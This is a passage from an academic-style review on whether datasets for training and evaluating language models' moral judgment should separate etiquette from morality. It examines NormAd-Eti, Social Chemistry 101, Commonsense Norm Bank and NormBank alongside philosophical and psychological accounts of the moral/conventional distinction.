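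Singh and colleagues found that even newer models' low scores in the table come largely from trouble judging whether a norm applies to the story, rather than from ignorance of a country's manners. Each answer combines that judgment with a second one, whether the character followed the norm. They asked about the two separately and scored each on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was given only the country instead of the rule, its score for whether the norm was followed fell from 0.97 to 0.88, while its score for whether the norm applied fell from 0.81 to 0.15.

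The collapse is mostly due to the test, because a model cannot identify a rule as irrelevant when the rule is not in its input. Still, the problem from the invented example occurred here in a real dataset, where a single percentage hid one strong result and one very weak one. This dataset contains only etiquette, so excluding morality was not enough to make the score easy to interpret.

Asking separate questions did not completely solve the problem for weaker models. When shown the rule, five small open models were on average 38 percentage points more likely to call it inapplicable if the character had broken it than if they had followed it. The models seem to have treated "this rule does not apply" as another way to express disapproval.

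NormAd-Eti labels each norm with a country, as the argument from place requires, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it treats culture as static and records only each country's dominant customs. They suggest that users might supply their own norms instead. NormAd-Eti also has no moral items, so it cannot show whether a model treats clearing one's plate in Cairo as bad manners or as a moral wrong. An evaluator has to include both kinds of norm in the same test to find out whether a model distinguishes them.

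### Fixed moral rules and learned conventions

The ethical argument for separation is that people should be able to teach a system new conventions but not that cruelty is fine. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, begins with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, picked up bigotry from them and went offline the same day. In Olson's view, a system that learns only from other people's verdicts has correct moral beliefs only by luck, since the opposite data would have given it the opposite beliefs. Conventions do not raise this worry, because if everyone in a town agrees that business meetings require a suit, that agreement makes it true there.

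Olson proposed using the moral/conventional task to measure how much a system depends on luck. A researcher trains the system on ordinary verdicts, then on the same verdicts reversed, and asks it after each round what is permissible. The reversed data stand in for the teacher who says there is no rule against hitting. The system's judgments about conventions should flip while its moral judgments stay the same.

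Olson and Forbus (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, built a system designed to pass a test of the moral-conventional distinction. It handles moral and conventional norms differently.

The system learns conventions from testimony, in the form of reports that an act is obligatory, optional or impermissible in some context. It combines these reports as evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory, which can leave some support unassigned when evidence is limited. This gives each possible verdict a lower bound on its support, called belief, and an upper bound, called plausibility. The system accepts a verdict when the average of the two bounds is at least 0.9.

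Olson and Forbus's system deduces moral norms from five hand-coded principles. Four prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping. Given that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, the system concludes that kicking a dog is impermissible. Such conclusions override testimony, no matter how many people say that kicking dogs is good.

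For the test, Olson and Forbus collected 109 transgressions from earlier moral/conventional studies, 34 moral and 75 conventional, and reversed all the verdicts, so that hitting people and eating with one's fingers both became obligatory. They then compared a version of the system with the five principles to one without them. Olson and Forbus report that the version with the principles still judged the moral cases correctly and also learned the new conventions.

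The experiment shows that the mechanism works once someone has sorted norms into moral and conventional, but it is weak evidence that the sorting is correct. Where the earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus relabelled it to agree with their own principles. They also added concepts by hand when the system's knowledge base lacked them. The result does not transfer directly to a language model, because the system reasons in formal logic and a language model has no separate store of principles that testimony cannot change.

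Olson concedes that the five principles are also testimony, from the people who encoded them, and that the design ranks those people above everyone else. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook. That is plausible for "do not harm", but it moves the disagreement to what counts as harm.

A dataset that separates conventional norms from moral ones could mark which verdicts a user or a local custom may override. A developer could then train a system to accept a new dress code but refuse a new rule that permits hitting.

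### How common separation is

Clausen and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets for assessing the moral judgment of language models. They left etiquette out of the survey's scope, reasoning that polite and impolite are not the same as right and wrong. They did not count how many of the 45 datasets make this distinction, but their other findings suggest that few builders make it explicitly.

Dataset builders could hardly separate morals from manners without some account of what morality is, and many offer none. Clausen and colleagues counted a theory as defined if the builders gave even one sentence of explanation. By that standard, the builders of 17 of the 45 datasets defined no theory. Nine of the 17 datasets had builders who named a theory without defining it, and the other eight had no stated theoretical basis.

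The datasets also borrow heavily from one another. Clausen and colleagues trace connections among 27 of the 45, most of which lead back to ETHICS, *Social Chemistry 101* or Scruples, a collection of personal dilemmas from Reddit. If those three do not separate morals from manners, builders who reuse their items inherit the mixture, often without mentioning it.

Even the survey's boundary is hard to maintain. It leaves out NormAd-Eti and other etiquette datasets but includes *Social Chemistry 101*, which has rules such as "it is rude to run a blender at 5am", and *NormBank*, which contains no ethical verdicts. In practice, researchers separate etiquette mainly by giving it its own datasets, but the datasets called "moral" still contain plenty of it.

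### Sorting without a theory

Builders who prefer to pool moral and etiquette rules can reasonably object that sorting them requires deciding what makes a rule moral, and philosophers have not agreed on that. Jiang and colleagues defended their bottom-up method, in which a model learns from people's collected judgments, on similar grounds. They called the application of ethical theories to complex real situations "arbitrary and simplistic".

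Earlier attempts to separate etiquette from morality lend this reply some support. Olson and Forbus could settle disputed cases only by consulting principles they had chosen themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues began with five categories from moral philosophy and still included an etiquette case, a man talking at the movies. A wrong tag can also do more damage than no tag. If a builder tags a rule against mocking someone's accent as etiquette, for instance, a system may learn that the rule doesn't apply where the locals don't mind.

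Talat and colleagues answer that pooling does not avoid theory. Training a model on average verdicts and then using it to give advice treats the majority's view as correct, which is a moral position, and a poor one where most people are prejudiced. They cite hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. This is a strong objection to treating Delphi's answers as guidance, but not an argument for sorting, because a corpus with every rule tagged "moral" or "etiquette" would still record the majority's prejudices as moral rules.

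Dataset builders can also separate etiquette from morality without judging each norm themselves. Rao and colleagues took every norm from the etiquette pages of the Cultural Atlas, whose editors had already decided, for their own purposes, what to count as etiquette. This approach does not help with a corpus built from Reddit titles, where a question about splitting a restaurant bill may be about manners, fairness or both.

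## The case for pooling etiquette and morals

Dataset builders who pool etiquette with morality do not have to decide whether splitting a restaurant bill is a matter of manners or fairness. This convenience would be a poor reason to pool them if people learned and stored the two kinds of rule separately, but some psychologists think people do not. Some philosophers also doubt that manners and morals are as different as the words suggest.

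### One mechanism for all norms

The best-developed alternative to Turiel's theory comes from Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, who proposed in 2006 that humans have innate mechanisms for learning norms from the people around them. *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality* (Kelly and Stich, 2008) explains the proposal and compares it with Turiel's view that morality and convention are separate domains.

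Sripada and Stich define a norm as a rule that requires or forbids some behaviour, whether or not a law or institution backs it. All human societies have norms and punish people who break them, but the norms vary enormously. Children acquire the norms of the group that raises them, whatever their ancestry. They know some norms by the age of three to five, and by nine, children in different societies show much of the variation found among adults. Sripada and Stich infer that the capacity to learn norms is innate and that culture supplies most of their content.

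Their model has two main parts. The first acquires norms by detecting signs that people nearby punish some behaviour and inferring the rule behind the punishment. It works automatically and people cannot turn it on or off at will, though it may shut down gradually from late adolescence. The second part stores the rules and motivates the person to follow them. It also detects violations by others and motivates the person to punish the violators, if only with anger or blame. These motives do not depend on what the person expects to gain. Someone who has internalised a norm against starting dinner before the oldest guest will feel bound by it even when nobody would notice a violation.

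In the model, the same database can hold rules about injuring people, preparing food, burying the dead and having sex, with no separate category for harm. Each entry can also specify how serious a breach is and whom the rule binds, such as everyone or only unmarried men.

Kelly and Stich had to build the opposing model themselves, because Turiel's school had said little about the mechanisms behind children's answers. In their version, the mind has two stores of rules. The moral store accepts only rules about harm, justice and rights, and includes the information that these rules apply everywhere and do not depend on authority. The conventional store holds all other rules, with the information that they apply only in some places and depend on authority. A child asked about hitting finds the rule in the moral store and answers from the information kept there.

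The two models make different predictions about the moral/conventional task.

| Question | Two-domain model | Sripada and Stich's model |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules will people treat as independent of authority? | Rules about harm, justice and rights | Any rule they have internalised as a norm, and perhaps some others |
| Will authority independence, generality and a justification from harm occur together? | Yes | Not regularly |
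| Will the pattern be the same in every culture? | Yes | There is no such pattern to find |

Kelly and Stich cite a study in which Shaun Nichols asked Americans about etiquette rules that forbid disgusting behaviour. Children judged breaches of these rules to be serious, wrong whatever an authority said, and wrong everywhere. College students also judged them serious and wrong whatever an authority said, but did not think the rules applied everywhere. Both sets of answers are hard to reconcile with the two-domain model, because the rules are not about harm, justice or rights.

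Sripada and Stich's model is compatible with these answers, but this is only weak support for it, because Kelly and Stich say the model leads them to expect almost any combination of answers in the task. Nichols's evidence therefore counts against the two-domain model more than it supports Sripada and Stich's.

The model also fits Nucci and Turiel's observation that preschool teachers responded with similar intensity to broken conventions and moral transgressions. A mechanism that detects punished behaviour would register evidence of a norm in both cases.

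### Rules outside the norm database

People follow many rules out of prudence or fear of the consequences, without any intrinsic urge to comply or to punish others. Sripada and Stich's model places these rules in different parts of the mind from the rules people do have an intrinsic urge to follow and enforce, which limits what a dataset builder can take from their theory.

The pajama rule may be stored outside the norm database. According to the model, people should regard any norm in the database as binding even when an authority permits breaking it, because their motive to follow it does not come from the authority. But most children in the early American studies said that wearing pajamas would be fine if the teacher allowed it. If the model is right, those children had probably internalised the rule against hitting as a norm and stored the dress code elsewhere. So even in a theory with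 a single norm database, the two standard examples belong in different places, at least for those children.

The theories still disagree about where the division falls. Turiel's divides rules by what they are about, while Sripada and Stich's divides them by whether a person has internalised them. A child in a community that enforces dress strictly might hold a rule about clothing as firmly as the rule against hitting. Kelly and Stich also allow that some rules against harm stay outside the database, in which case people would expect that an authority could suspend them.

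This gives dataset builders a reason not to separate rules about manners from rules about harm, but it does not justify including everything people say one should do. Advice to take prescribed medicine, for example, is ordinarily a matter of prudence, so the theory does not support scoring it alongside hitting.

Sripada and Stich's model supports keeping manners and morals in a single database more strongly than it supports rating them on a single scale. In the model, an entry specifies who must follow the rule and how others should respond to a breach, while a verdict of "bad" includes neither.

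### The "should" of etiquette

Someone who favours separating the two might reply that morality has a kind of authority that manners lack, regardless of the psychological evidence. The philosopher Philippa Foot examined this idea in 1972. Kant had distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which depend on what a person wants, from categorical ones, which do not. "You should take the early train" is hypothetical because it no longer applies if the traveller does not want to arrive early. "You should keep your promises" still applies when someone stops caring about promises, and many philosophers took this as a sign of morality's special authority.

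Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette, like moral rules, apply to people regardless of what they want. Suppose that etiquette requires a guest to answer a formal third-person invitation in the third person. A guest who replies "Sure, see you there" has broken the rule, even if they think it is silly and don't care about pleasing the host. Yet hardly anyone thinks that etiquette has a special authority over us. If morality does, it must be for some reason other than that its rules apply regardless of what people want.

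Foot then argued that someone who does not care about morality may be wicked without being irrational. She later gave up that conclusion, but the comparison with etiquette does not depend on it.

On Gewirth's view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, moral obligations hold regardless of a person's desires or institutional practices. Etiquette also applies regardless of desires, so it doesn't differ from morality in that respect. It does depend on practices, though, because a guest would have no duty to reply in the third person if hosts stopped issuing invitations that way.

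Joseph Heath, another philosopher, argues that moral rules are a kind of social norm. On this kind of view, moral rules are a subset of the rules that a society's members teach and enforce, much as criminal laws are a subset of laws. Some of the definitions of morality that philosophers debated in the last century would fit this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions proposals that moral rules are those whose violation brings social sanctions, such as reproach from neighbours, and that transgressors punish themselves with guilt or shame. Someone who runs a blender at 5am may well face reproach and feel guilty. A competing proposal, that moral principles override all others, would exclude most manners, since most people would interrupt a toast to help a choking guest.

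Any such view has difficulty explaining a person who condemns the norms of her own society. An abolitionist in a slaveholding town was not describing a rule that her neighbours enforced. A defender of the view can answer that she appealed to other norms her neighbours accepted, such as norms against cruelty, and asked them to be consistent, as reformers often do. But this answer means that people use some norms to criticise others, and they seldom use rules about forks and invitations that way.

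If Heath is right, moral rules and manners can justifiably go in the same collection. But members of a species still differ from the rest of their genus, so a tag that distinguishes moral rules from manners could still be useful.

### Manners as a way of showing respect

Whereas Heath brings morality closer to social norms, Sarah Buss (1999) argues that manners have moral importance of their own. In her view, an essential function of good manners is to let people acknowledge one another's dignity directly. Someone who interrupts, ignores a greeting or sneers treats the other person as not worth the trouble, which can be wrong even if it does no further harm.

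Buss's argument allows manners to vary from place to place. Local convention determines which gestures show respect, but the reason for showing respect does not depend on local convention. In NormAd-Eti's story about the Egyptian dinner, for example, the rule about leaving food is a convention, while the duty to show appreciation to a host is arguably moral.

Confucian writers have long treated manners and morality as parts of one subject. Their term *li*, usually translated as "ritual", covers mourning rites, court ceremonies and everyday acts such as greeting a guest. When a student in the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to Confucius, asks about goodness, Confucius tells him to restrain himself and return to ritual. On this view, people become considerate partly by practising considerate behaviour until the attitude follows. Someone trained in this tradition would find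 it odd for a dataset to separate greetings from ethics.

The tradition does allow some details of ritual to change. In another passage, Confucius says that ritual calls for a ceremonial cap of linen, but people now wear silk because it is more economical, and he follows the majority. Ritual also calls for bowing before going up the steps to the hall. People now bow at the top instead, and Confucius refuses to follow them because he considers it arrogant. Both rules belong to etiquette, but he judges each change by what it expresses.

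Kelly and Stich give a modern example of the same overlap. They write that in their culture, wearing a clown suit to one's father's funeral would break a convention and also be a moral transgression. The colour and cut of mourning clothes are conventional, but an outfit that everyone present understands as mockery hurts the other mourners.

Buss's argument is the best philosophical argument for pooling because it explains why so many ordinary rules are hard to classify as either etiquette or morality. But it covers only part of etiquette. Some rules, such as which fork to use for fish, express little or no respect, and a person who uses the wrong fork out of ignorance has not insulted anyone. A gesture also shows respect only where people understand it that way, so a dataset builder who accepts Buss's argument needs to know where each rule applies.

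### How Social Chemistry 101 came to mix them

Forbes and colleagues wanted to record the unspoken rules that people use to understand everyday situations, not to settle any of these questions. Their definition of social norms includes rules against harming or killing people, rules of politeness and personal space, and rules that hold a community together, such as respect for the elderly.

Social Chemistry 101 starts from 104,000 situations. About 32,000 came from a Reddit forum for confessions and 30,000 from one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Another 30,000 were sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short stories about ordinary events, and 12,000 were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby.

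A pool of 137 crowd workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb prompted by these situations. Each rule had to make sense to someone who had not seen the situation, without being too vague or too specific. The instructions gave a rule about sharing mac and cheese with a younger brother as an example of one that was too specific, and a rule about being selfish as an acceptable one. Workers also had to base each rule for a situation on a different idea, rather than restate the same rule in reverse. The rules average ten words, and about 260,000 are unique.

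This method almost guarantees a mixture, because real situations rarely involve only one sort of rule. For a Dear Abby headline about party guests who made themselves too much at home, workers wrote rules about respecting other people's property, admitting to breaking something, turning down invitations, and leaving people out of a get-together. The first two are close to what Turiel would call moral. The other two concern manners, though leaving someone out can also be unkind. A dataset builder who wanted only moral rules would have had to discard some rules that workers thought relevant to the same party.

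Pooling the two can also help with conflicts between rules. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list rules against injuring people, stealing and betraying a friend, and one that allows wanting revenge. They treat such conflicts as components of a moral dilemma. Etiquette can conflict with morality in the same way, as when a guest has to decide whether to correct a host who has said something cruel. A system trained on separate datasets for manners and morals might never have seen an example that contained both.

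Forbes and colleagues call their approach descriptive, in contrast to ethical theories that prescribe what people ought to do. They ask people for their judgments and record the answers. They hoped large-scale crowdsourcing and language models would let their field contribute to descriptive ethics. Leaving out manners would have been hard to justify given this aim, since someone describing what a community approves and disapproves of has no more reason to omit rudeness than theft.

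The same aim shaped the annotation. For each written rule, a worker recorded how good or bad the writer meant to say the action was, even if the worker disagreed, and separately estimated how many people would agree with the rule. The dataset can therefore include an unpopular opinion without presenting it as the general view, as long as later users keep both answers.

### How Commonsense Norm Bank was assembled

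Jiang and colleagues wanted a much larger corpus to train Delphi, so they built Commonsense Norm Bank by converting existing datasets to a common format. Its sources include Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives in which a character pursues a goal in an acceptable or unacceptable way. They also include the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains online posts labeled for whether they are offensive and which groups they demean.

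| Source | Items in Norm Bank | What the items contain |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1,449,134 | Rules of thumb, and actions taken from them |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Acceptable and unacceptable actions in a story |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Pairs of situations to compare |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | The act of posting a particular message |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Short commonsense scenarios |
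| Total | 1,670,620 | |

Social Chemistry 101 supplies about 87% of the corpus's items. Moral Stories also started from rules in Social Chemistry 101, so about 95% of the corpus traces back to that collection. The corpus has 1.7 million items but fewer human judgments, because Jiang and colleagues made roughly five items from each of the 292,000 rules in Social Chemistry 101.

They did this partly by adding the original situation to an action and by rewriting statements as questions. They also reversed rules automatically. For example, a worker wrote that it is okay to turn down trips one doesn't want to attend. The reversed version says that this is wrong, and the corpus pairs it with the answer "No, it's ok". These variations teach a model to handle different phrasings, but they add no new opinions about turning down trips.

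In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) defend pooling by appealing to the dispute in psychology. They cite three works by critics of Turiel's school, including Stich, for the view that no conceptually coherent distinction exists between moral norms and social conventions. On that basis, they take an "inclusive approach" and accept judgments of a wide range of "socio-moral actions".

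This goes further than Kelly and Stich do in their 2008 chapter. They say it is unclear what it would mean to ask whether their criticism leaves no moral-conventional distinction at all. They think the everyday concepts of a moral rule and a conventional rule almost certainly pick out different sets of rules, and suspect the sets overlap. But they do reject the distinction as Turiel draws it, with its fixed cluster of answers. Overlap is a good reason to let one rule carry both labels, but a weaker reason to use no labels.

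Jiang and colleagues' second argument does not depend on the psychology. They think researchers should keep their own values out of the system as far as possible, and a researcher who starts from principles must choose them. They follow John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that a philosopher could present many cases to many people and look for patterns in their judgments. Sorting rules into morality and etiquette before training would reintroduce the researcher's opinion.

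Jiang and colleagues admit that they could not avoid such choices entirely. They included the Social Bias Inference Corpus to counteract racism and sexism in the other judgments, which is itself a moral aim. They also note that Rawls later amended his method so that principles of justice and people's judgments could correct each other. Their practice suggests that they objected more to large theoretical commitments than to decisions about content. A dataset builder could share that attitude and still tag a rule about forks as etiquette.

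### Two rules on one scale

Tracing a rule through both projects shows how much information pooling removes and at which stage. Two examples are the rule about the blender at 5am and Forbes and colleagues' rule against injuring a person, which they give for the situation "Punching someone".

In *Social Chemistry 101*, a worker splits each rule into an action and a judgment, then rates the judgment on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". In the guidelines, "bad" covers what is frowned upon, rude or unkind, such as littering, and "very bad" covers what is spiteful, malicious or insulting, such as slashing someone's tires. The word "rude" therefore puts the blender at "bad". A worker could reasonably rate the injury "bad" or "very bad".

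Norm Bank reduces the five steps to three classes, which are positive, discretionary and negative. Both rules end up in the same class.

| Stage | The blender | The injury |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" | "It is unacceptable to injure a person" |
| Action | Running the blender at 5am | Injuring a person |
| Judgment in words | It's rude | It's unacceptable |
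| Five-step scale | Bad | Bad or very bad |
| Norm Bank class | Negative | Negative |

The wording of each judgment preserves the difference. Norm Bank keeps each worker's phrase as a second answer for training, so a model can learn to call the blender rude and the injury unacceptable. Norm Bank does not use most of the rules' other labels, including the one that marks a rule as morality or as a social norm.

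Even the wording is less informative for the other sources. ETHICS records only whether an act is wrong, so Jiang and colleagues drew a phrase for each item from a list they had written. They did much the same for Moral Stories and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. In those parts of Norm Bank, a model can't learn anything about how an annotator regarded an act from the choice between two negative phrases.

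Automatic scoring also ignores the wording of answers. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 1,000 phrases into positive and negative groups and counted an answer as correct if it fell in the right group, so calling it "rude" to injure a person would count as correct. They also asked people whether 1,000 of the model's answers were plausible, which could catch such a mistake.

The pooling in *Social Chemistry 101* is therefore fairly mild, since the dataset keeps several ways to tell the two rules apart. Norm Bank removes most of them when it converts the data. A builder can agree with *Social Chemistry 101*'s reasons for mixing manners and morals without copying Norm Bank's format.

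### Whether pooling turns custom into ethics

Critics such as Talat and colleagues object that such a corpus presents customs and practical advice as ethics. Defenders can answer that a shared scale need not measure morality. "Negative" could mean only that people disapprove, as they do of both noisy and violent neighbours. Jiang and colleagues say they release Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, without endorsing them.

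However, their own vocabulary undermines this answer. They describe the three classes as morally positive, discretionary and negative, and they call the corpus a "moral textbook". Under those names, running a blender at 5am is indeed classified as a moral offence. Renaming the scale would easily meet this part of the objection. "Approved" and "disapproved" would describe the data more accurately, and *NormBank*, a separate project despite its name, avoided the problem by asking what behaviour people expect in a setting.

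Another reply to critics draws on Buss's argument that rudeness is often a failure of respect. If that is right, many of the rules they call mere custom were partly moral before they entered any dataset. But this reply does not cover cases involving a fork, a Mormon's cup of coffee, or soy milk and an allergy, and Norm Bank has no separate class for them.

Better class names also would not indicate what could change a verdict. A model might learn this from examples that describe the circumstances, and Norm Bank contains many of those, but it could not do so from the class "negative" alone.

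The remaining problem is that the corpus's judgments come mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States. Jiang and colleagues report this and acknowledge that it limits Delphi's cultural awareness. In Sripada and Stich's theory, people fill their norm databases from the community around them, which makes this limitation more serious. A builder who relies on that theory to justify pooling etiquette with morality should therefore record which community each rule came from.

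## The case for labelling features of each rule

A feature label might record which community a rule came from. A builder who gives every rule a full set of these labels can keep manners and morals in one corpus without deciding which rules are "moral".

This position combines ideas from several works, and no single author defends all of it. The philosopher Nicholas Southwood supplies a question that annotators could answer, but he wants to vindicate the moral-conventional distinction, not do without it. *Social Chemistry 101* and *NormBank* attach many labels to each rule, but they do not present the labels as a way to avoid the dispute in psychology.

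### Southwood's question about grounds

In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Southwood (2011) proposes the Grounds View, on which moral and conventional judgments differ in what the person judging takes to justify them. He rejects two common alternatives. The Form View holds that the judgments differ in logical form, for example because moral judgments are universal or unconditional. The Content View holds that they differ in subject matter, so that moral judgments might be about respect for persons and conventional ones about respect for tradition.

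Southwood's standard example of a convention is the custom among Oxford dons of passing the port to the left. A don who objects when a guest passes it to the right has to mention this custom at some point to explain why, while someone who objects to hitting can explain why without mentioning any custom. Southwood therefore calls conventional judgments practice-dependent and moral judgments practice-independent.

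W. A. Edmundson, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell, a website about legal scholarship, explains why Southwood thinks subject matter cannot settle whether a judgment is moral. Two people may both judge that we must respect others, the first because of what people are owed and the second because the law or local custom requires it. Only the first has made a moral judgment. On this view, "moral" describes a person's judgment rather than a rule, so a corpus would have to record how many annotators held a rule on each ground.

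According to Southwood, a social practice can play a derivative role in a moral judgment by creating the conditions in which a moral principle applies. A driver in Australia might keep left because driving on the right would kill someone. Her reason is the danger, even though custom determines which side is dangerous.

Southwood did not write survey questions, but a builder could turn his proposal into one. After an annotator has called an act wrong and said why, the builder would ask, "Does your reason depend on there being a rule or custom about this?" The annotator would choose from three answers:

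- No.
- Yes, the rule or custom is at least part of the reason.
- Only because the custom affects who gets hurt or treated unfairly.

Most people would presumably answer "no" about hitting, "yes" about the port, and "only because" about pushing into a queue. The justification question in the moral/conventional task is similar, but researchers sort the replies by topic, so "She took his turn" would count as an appeal to fairness. With Southwood's question, researchers would also record that there are no turns to take where people do not queue.

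The philosophers who reviewed Southwood's work doubt that moral and conventional judgments can be separated so neatly by their grounds. Edmundson imagines a don who defends the port custom by appealing only to some general value that the custom expresses. The don's reason seems practice-independent, yet most people would still call his judgment conventional. Southwood replies that such a defence leaves out that the practice is the don's own and that he is attached to it.

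Southwood and three colleagues extended the proposal from judgments to norms in their 2013 book *Explaining Norms*. In a review of the book, Henderson (2014) raises the case of marital fidelity. Most people's reasons for it involve the institution of marriage, so the rule seems to count as a social norm rather than a moral one. Southwood and his colleagues can avoid this result by saying that marriage plays only a derivative role. But Henderson worries that the same move would reclassify most social norms as moral ones, since people often follow them out of concern for harm, loyalty or fairness.

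Gaus (2014), who also reviewed *Explaining Norms*, objects that some norms are both social and moral. John Rawls, for instance, thought it rational to act on principles of justice only if most other people do too. A duty to respect property might likewise bind only where others generally respect it. The book's definitions rule out such norms because they do not allow a moral norm to rest even partly on a social practice.

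These objections weaken Southwood's own project more than they weaken the case for feature labels. An annotator can report that the rule about property depends on a practice and also concerns fairness, and the builder does not have to decide which feature makes it the rule it is. Henderson's worry still applies to feature labels. If annotators cannot reliably tell "yes" from "only because", the builder will have to merge the two answers, and the labels will no longer distinguish the port example from the queue example.

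### What *Social Chemistry 101* records

Most of the labels in *Social Chemistry 101* are features in this sense. Workers labelled an action "illegal", "depends/tolerated" or "legal" where they live. They rated how much cultural pressure they or people they know feel about it, from strong pressure against to strong pressure for. They also estimated how many people would agree with a rule, using five bands from about 1% to over 90%.

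These labels are similar to the criterion judgments but don't record them. Legality shows what the authorities forbid now, not whether an act would become acceptable if they permitted it. Expected agreement differs from generality because nearly everyone in a town might agree that visitors should take their shoes off at the door without thinking that the rule holds abroad.

The labels still separate features of a rule that a single scale merges. Forbes and colleagues plotted the labels against one another and found actions that workers rated as good or bad but under no cultural pressure, and neutral actions under strong pressure. They offer the plots as illustrations and make no quantitative claims from them.

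Workers also assigned each rule to a category: "morality/ethics", "social norms", "advice" or "it is what it is" (for example, "It is nice to be tall"). They could choose any number of categories, but the instructions encouraged them to pick the best one or two. Forbes and colleagues designed the label to separate the rules they most wanted, about morality and social norms, from advice and plain description. They say that the lines between categories "are not always clear", and they used all the rules in their experiments, whatever the category.

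The raw data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, illustrate the problem. In response to a sentence about cooking after cleaning the house, someone wrote that making dinner is more economical than eating out. One worker labelled the rule as description, while another, apparently annotating the same rule, labelled it as both a social norm and advice.

The category can also depend on how someone words a rule. Slides from a University of Washington course give three norms about noise at night, all of which a neighbour would break by running a blender at 5am. The slides label "It's rude to make loud noises" a social norm, being considerate of other people's need for sleep a moral norm, and following household rules for everyone's benefit an ethical norm.

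### How well people and models matched the labels

Forbes and colleagues trained language models to write new rules and had people check whether the rules fitted their labels. In one test, the model generated both the labels and the rule. In a harder one, it wrote a rule to fit labels that annotators had already assigned for the situation. The baseline was human-written rules picked at random. The scores are micro-F1, which pools all the labelling decisions and runs from 0 for no matches to 1 for a perfect match. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, had the highest category score in the harder test.

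| Label | Random rule, its own labels | GPT-2 XL, its own labels | Random rule, assigned labels | GPT-2 XL, assigned labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Moral foundations | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Expected agreement with the rule | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Legality | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

"Moral foundations" are five themes, such as care and loyalty, from a theory associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt.

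The category scores measure whether a person would put a generated rule in its target category, not whether the model can tell morality from manners. The score of 0.73 for a random rule with its own labels involves no model, so it seems to show roughly how well one person's categories match another's. GPT-2 XL's 0.75 is about as good as could be expected with labels this fuzzy. With assigned labels, GPT-2 XL scored 0.71, well above the baseline of 0.59, which a random rule could reach simply because some categories are common.

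The results also give reason to doubt that narrow features are easier to label than broad categories. Even for human-written rules, agreement and cultural pressure scored well below category. The comparison is rough, because agreement and cultural pressure each use a five-step scale and micro-F1 gives no credit for near misses. Legality scored high, but GPT-2 XL's rules matched an assigned legality label no better than a random rule did.

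### Whose answers the labels record

In *Norms and Conventions*, Southwood and Eriksson (2011) argue that a norm is always the norm of some group. They say it makes no sense to ask whether "women must wear headscarves" is a norm without saying among whom. If they are right, every feature label needs to specify a group.

The public version of *Social Chemistry 101* does not include the annotators' gender, age or income, so *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* had to ask the dataset's creators, Forbes and colleagues, for them. Forbes and colleagues had checked for differences between workers on the 400 rules used in that study. Women and people in urban areas tended to expect more agreement with a judgment, and workers in more Democratic states reported slightly different cultural pressure. These effects were small, but 94% of the workers had lived in the United States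 for at least ten years, so the check could show little about differences between countries.

The Global Study of Everyday Norms comes closer to what feature labels require. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* describes the study, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours were in each of 10 situations. Participants could also say that a behaviour was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, so a builder can see whether two societies object to the same behaviour for different reasons. The samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of the participants were students.

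### *NormBank*'s settings and roles

*NormBank* ties its 155,000 norms to circumstances. It gave annotators a behaviour and a setting and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected, whereas most dataset builders start with a situation and ask what people should do in it. Annotators answered by combining conditions, such as a person's role or age, the time of day or the country. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist and from a patient who is checking in.

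Conditions can interact in ways that a list of separate rules would miss. *NormBank* gives the example of drinking soda, which is usually acceptable for people at work, including waiters, but not for a waiter who is serving customers.

A builder could use the same format for criterion judgments, although *NormBank* was not designed for this. Adding the condition "the host has said it is fine" would test authority independence, and changing the country would test generality. But the annotators were all in the United States, so a norm for another country may record only what an American thinks is normal there. One annotator marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it unexpected.

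The three verdicts in *NormBank* cause a different problem, because "expected" covers both what duty requires and what is very likely to happen, and "unexpected" covers both taboo and merely rare behaviour. Southwood and Eriksson insist on keeping these apart. In their example, owning two vehicles may be the statistical norm for Australian households, but a household with one has done nothing wrong. A system that has learned only that a behaviour is unexpected cannot predict whether anyone would mind it. A dataset that avoids the word "moral" therefore still needs a label that records disapproval.

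### Four rules with feature labels

The table gives a hypothetical example of feature labels for four acts. It draws on separate studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, and no existing corpus contains it.

| Act | Authority independence | Generality | Perceived harm | Population asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a classmate | Yes | Yes | Yes, to the victim | Children in the early American studies |
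| Wearing pajamas to school | No | No | No, their reasons are rules and expectations | Children in the early American studies |
| Spitting in one's own glass at dinner, then drinking from it | Yes | No | Yes, according to 71% | American college students, with a later sample for harm |
| A widow eating fish | Probably, but the questions differed from Turiel's | Probably, but the questions differed from Turiel's | Yes, it may lead her to offend her husband's spirit | Hindu residents of Bhubaneswar, India |

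A domain label would lose little information about the first two acts, because anyone who knows that hitting is labelled "moral" and wearing pajamas "conventional" can predict the other entries in each row.

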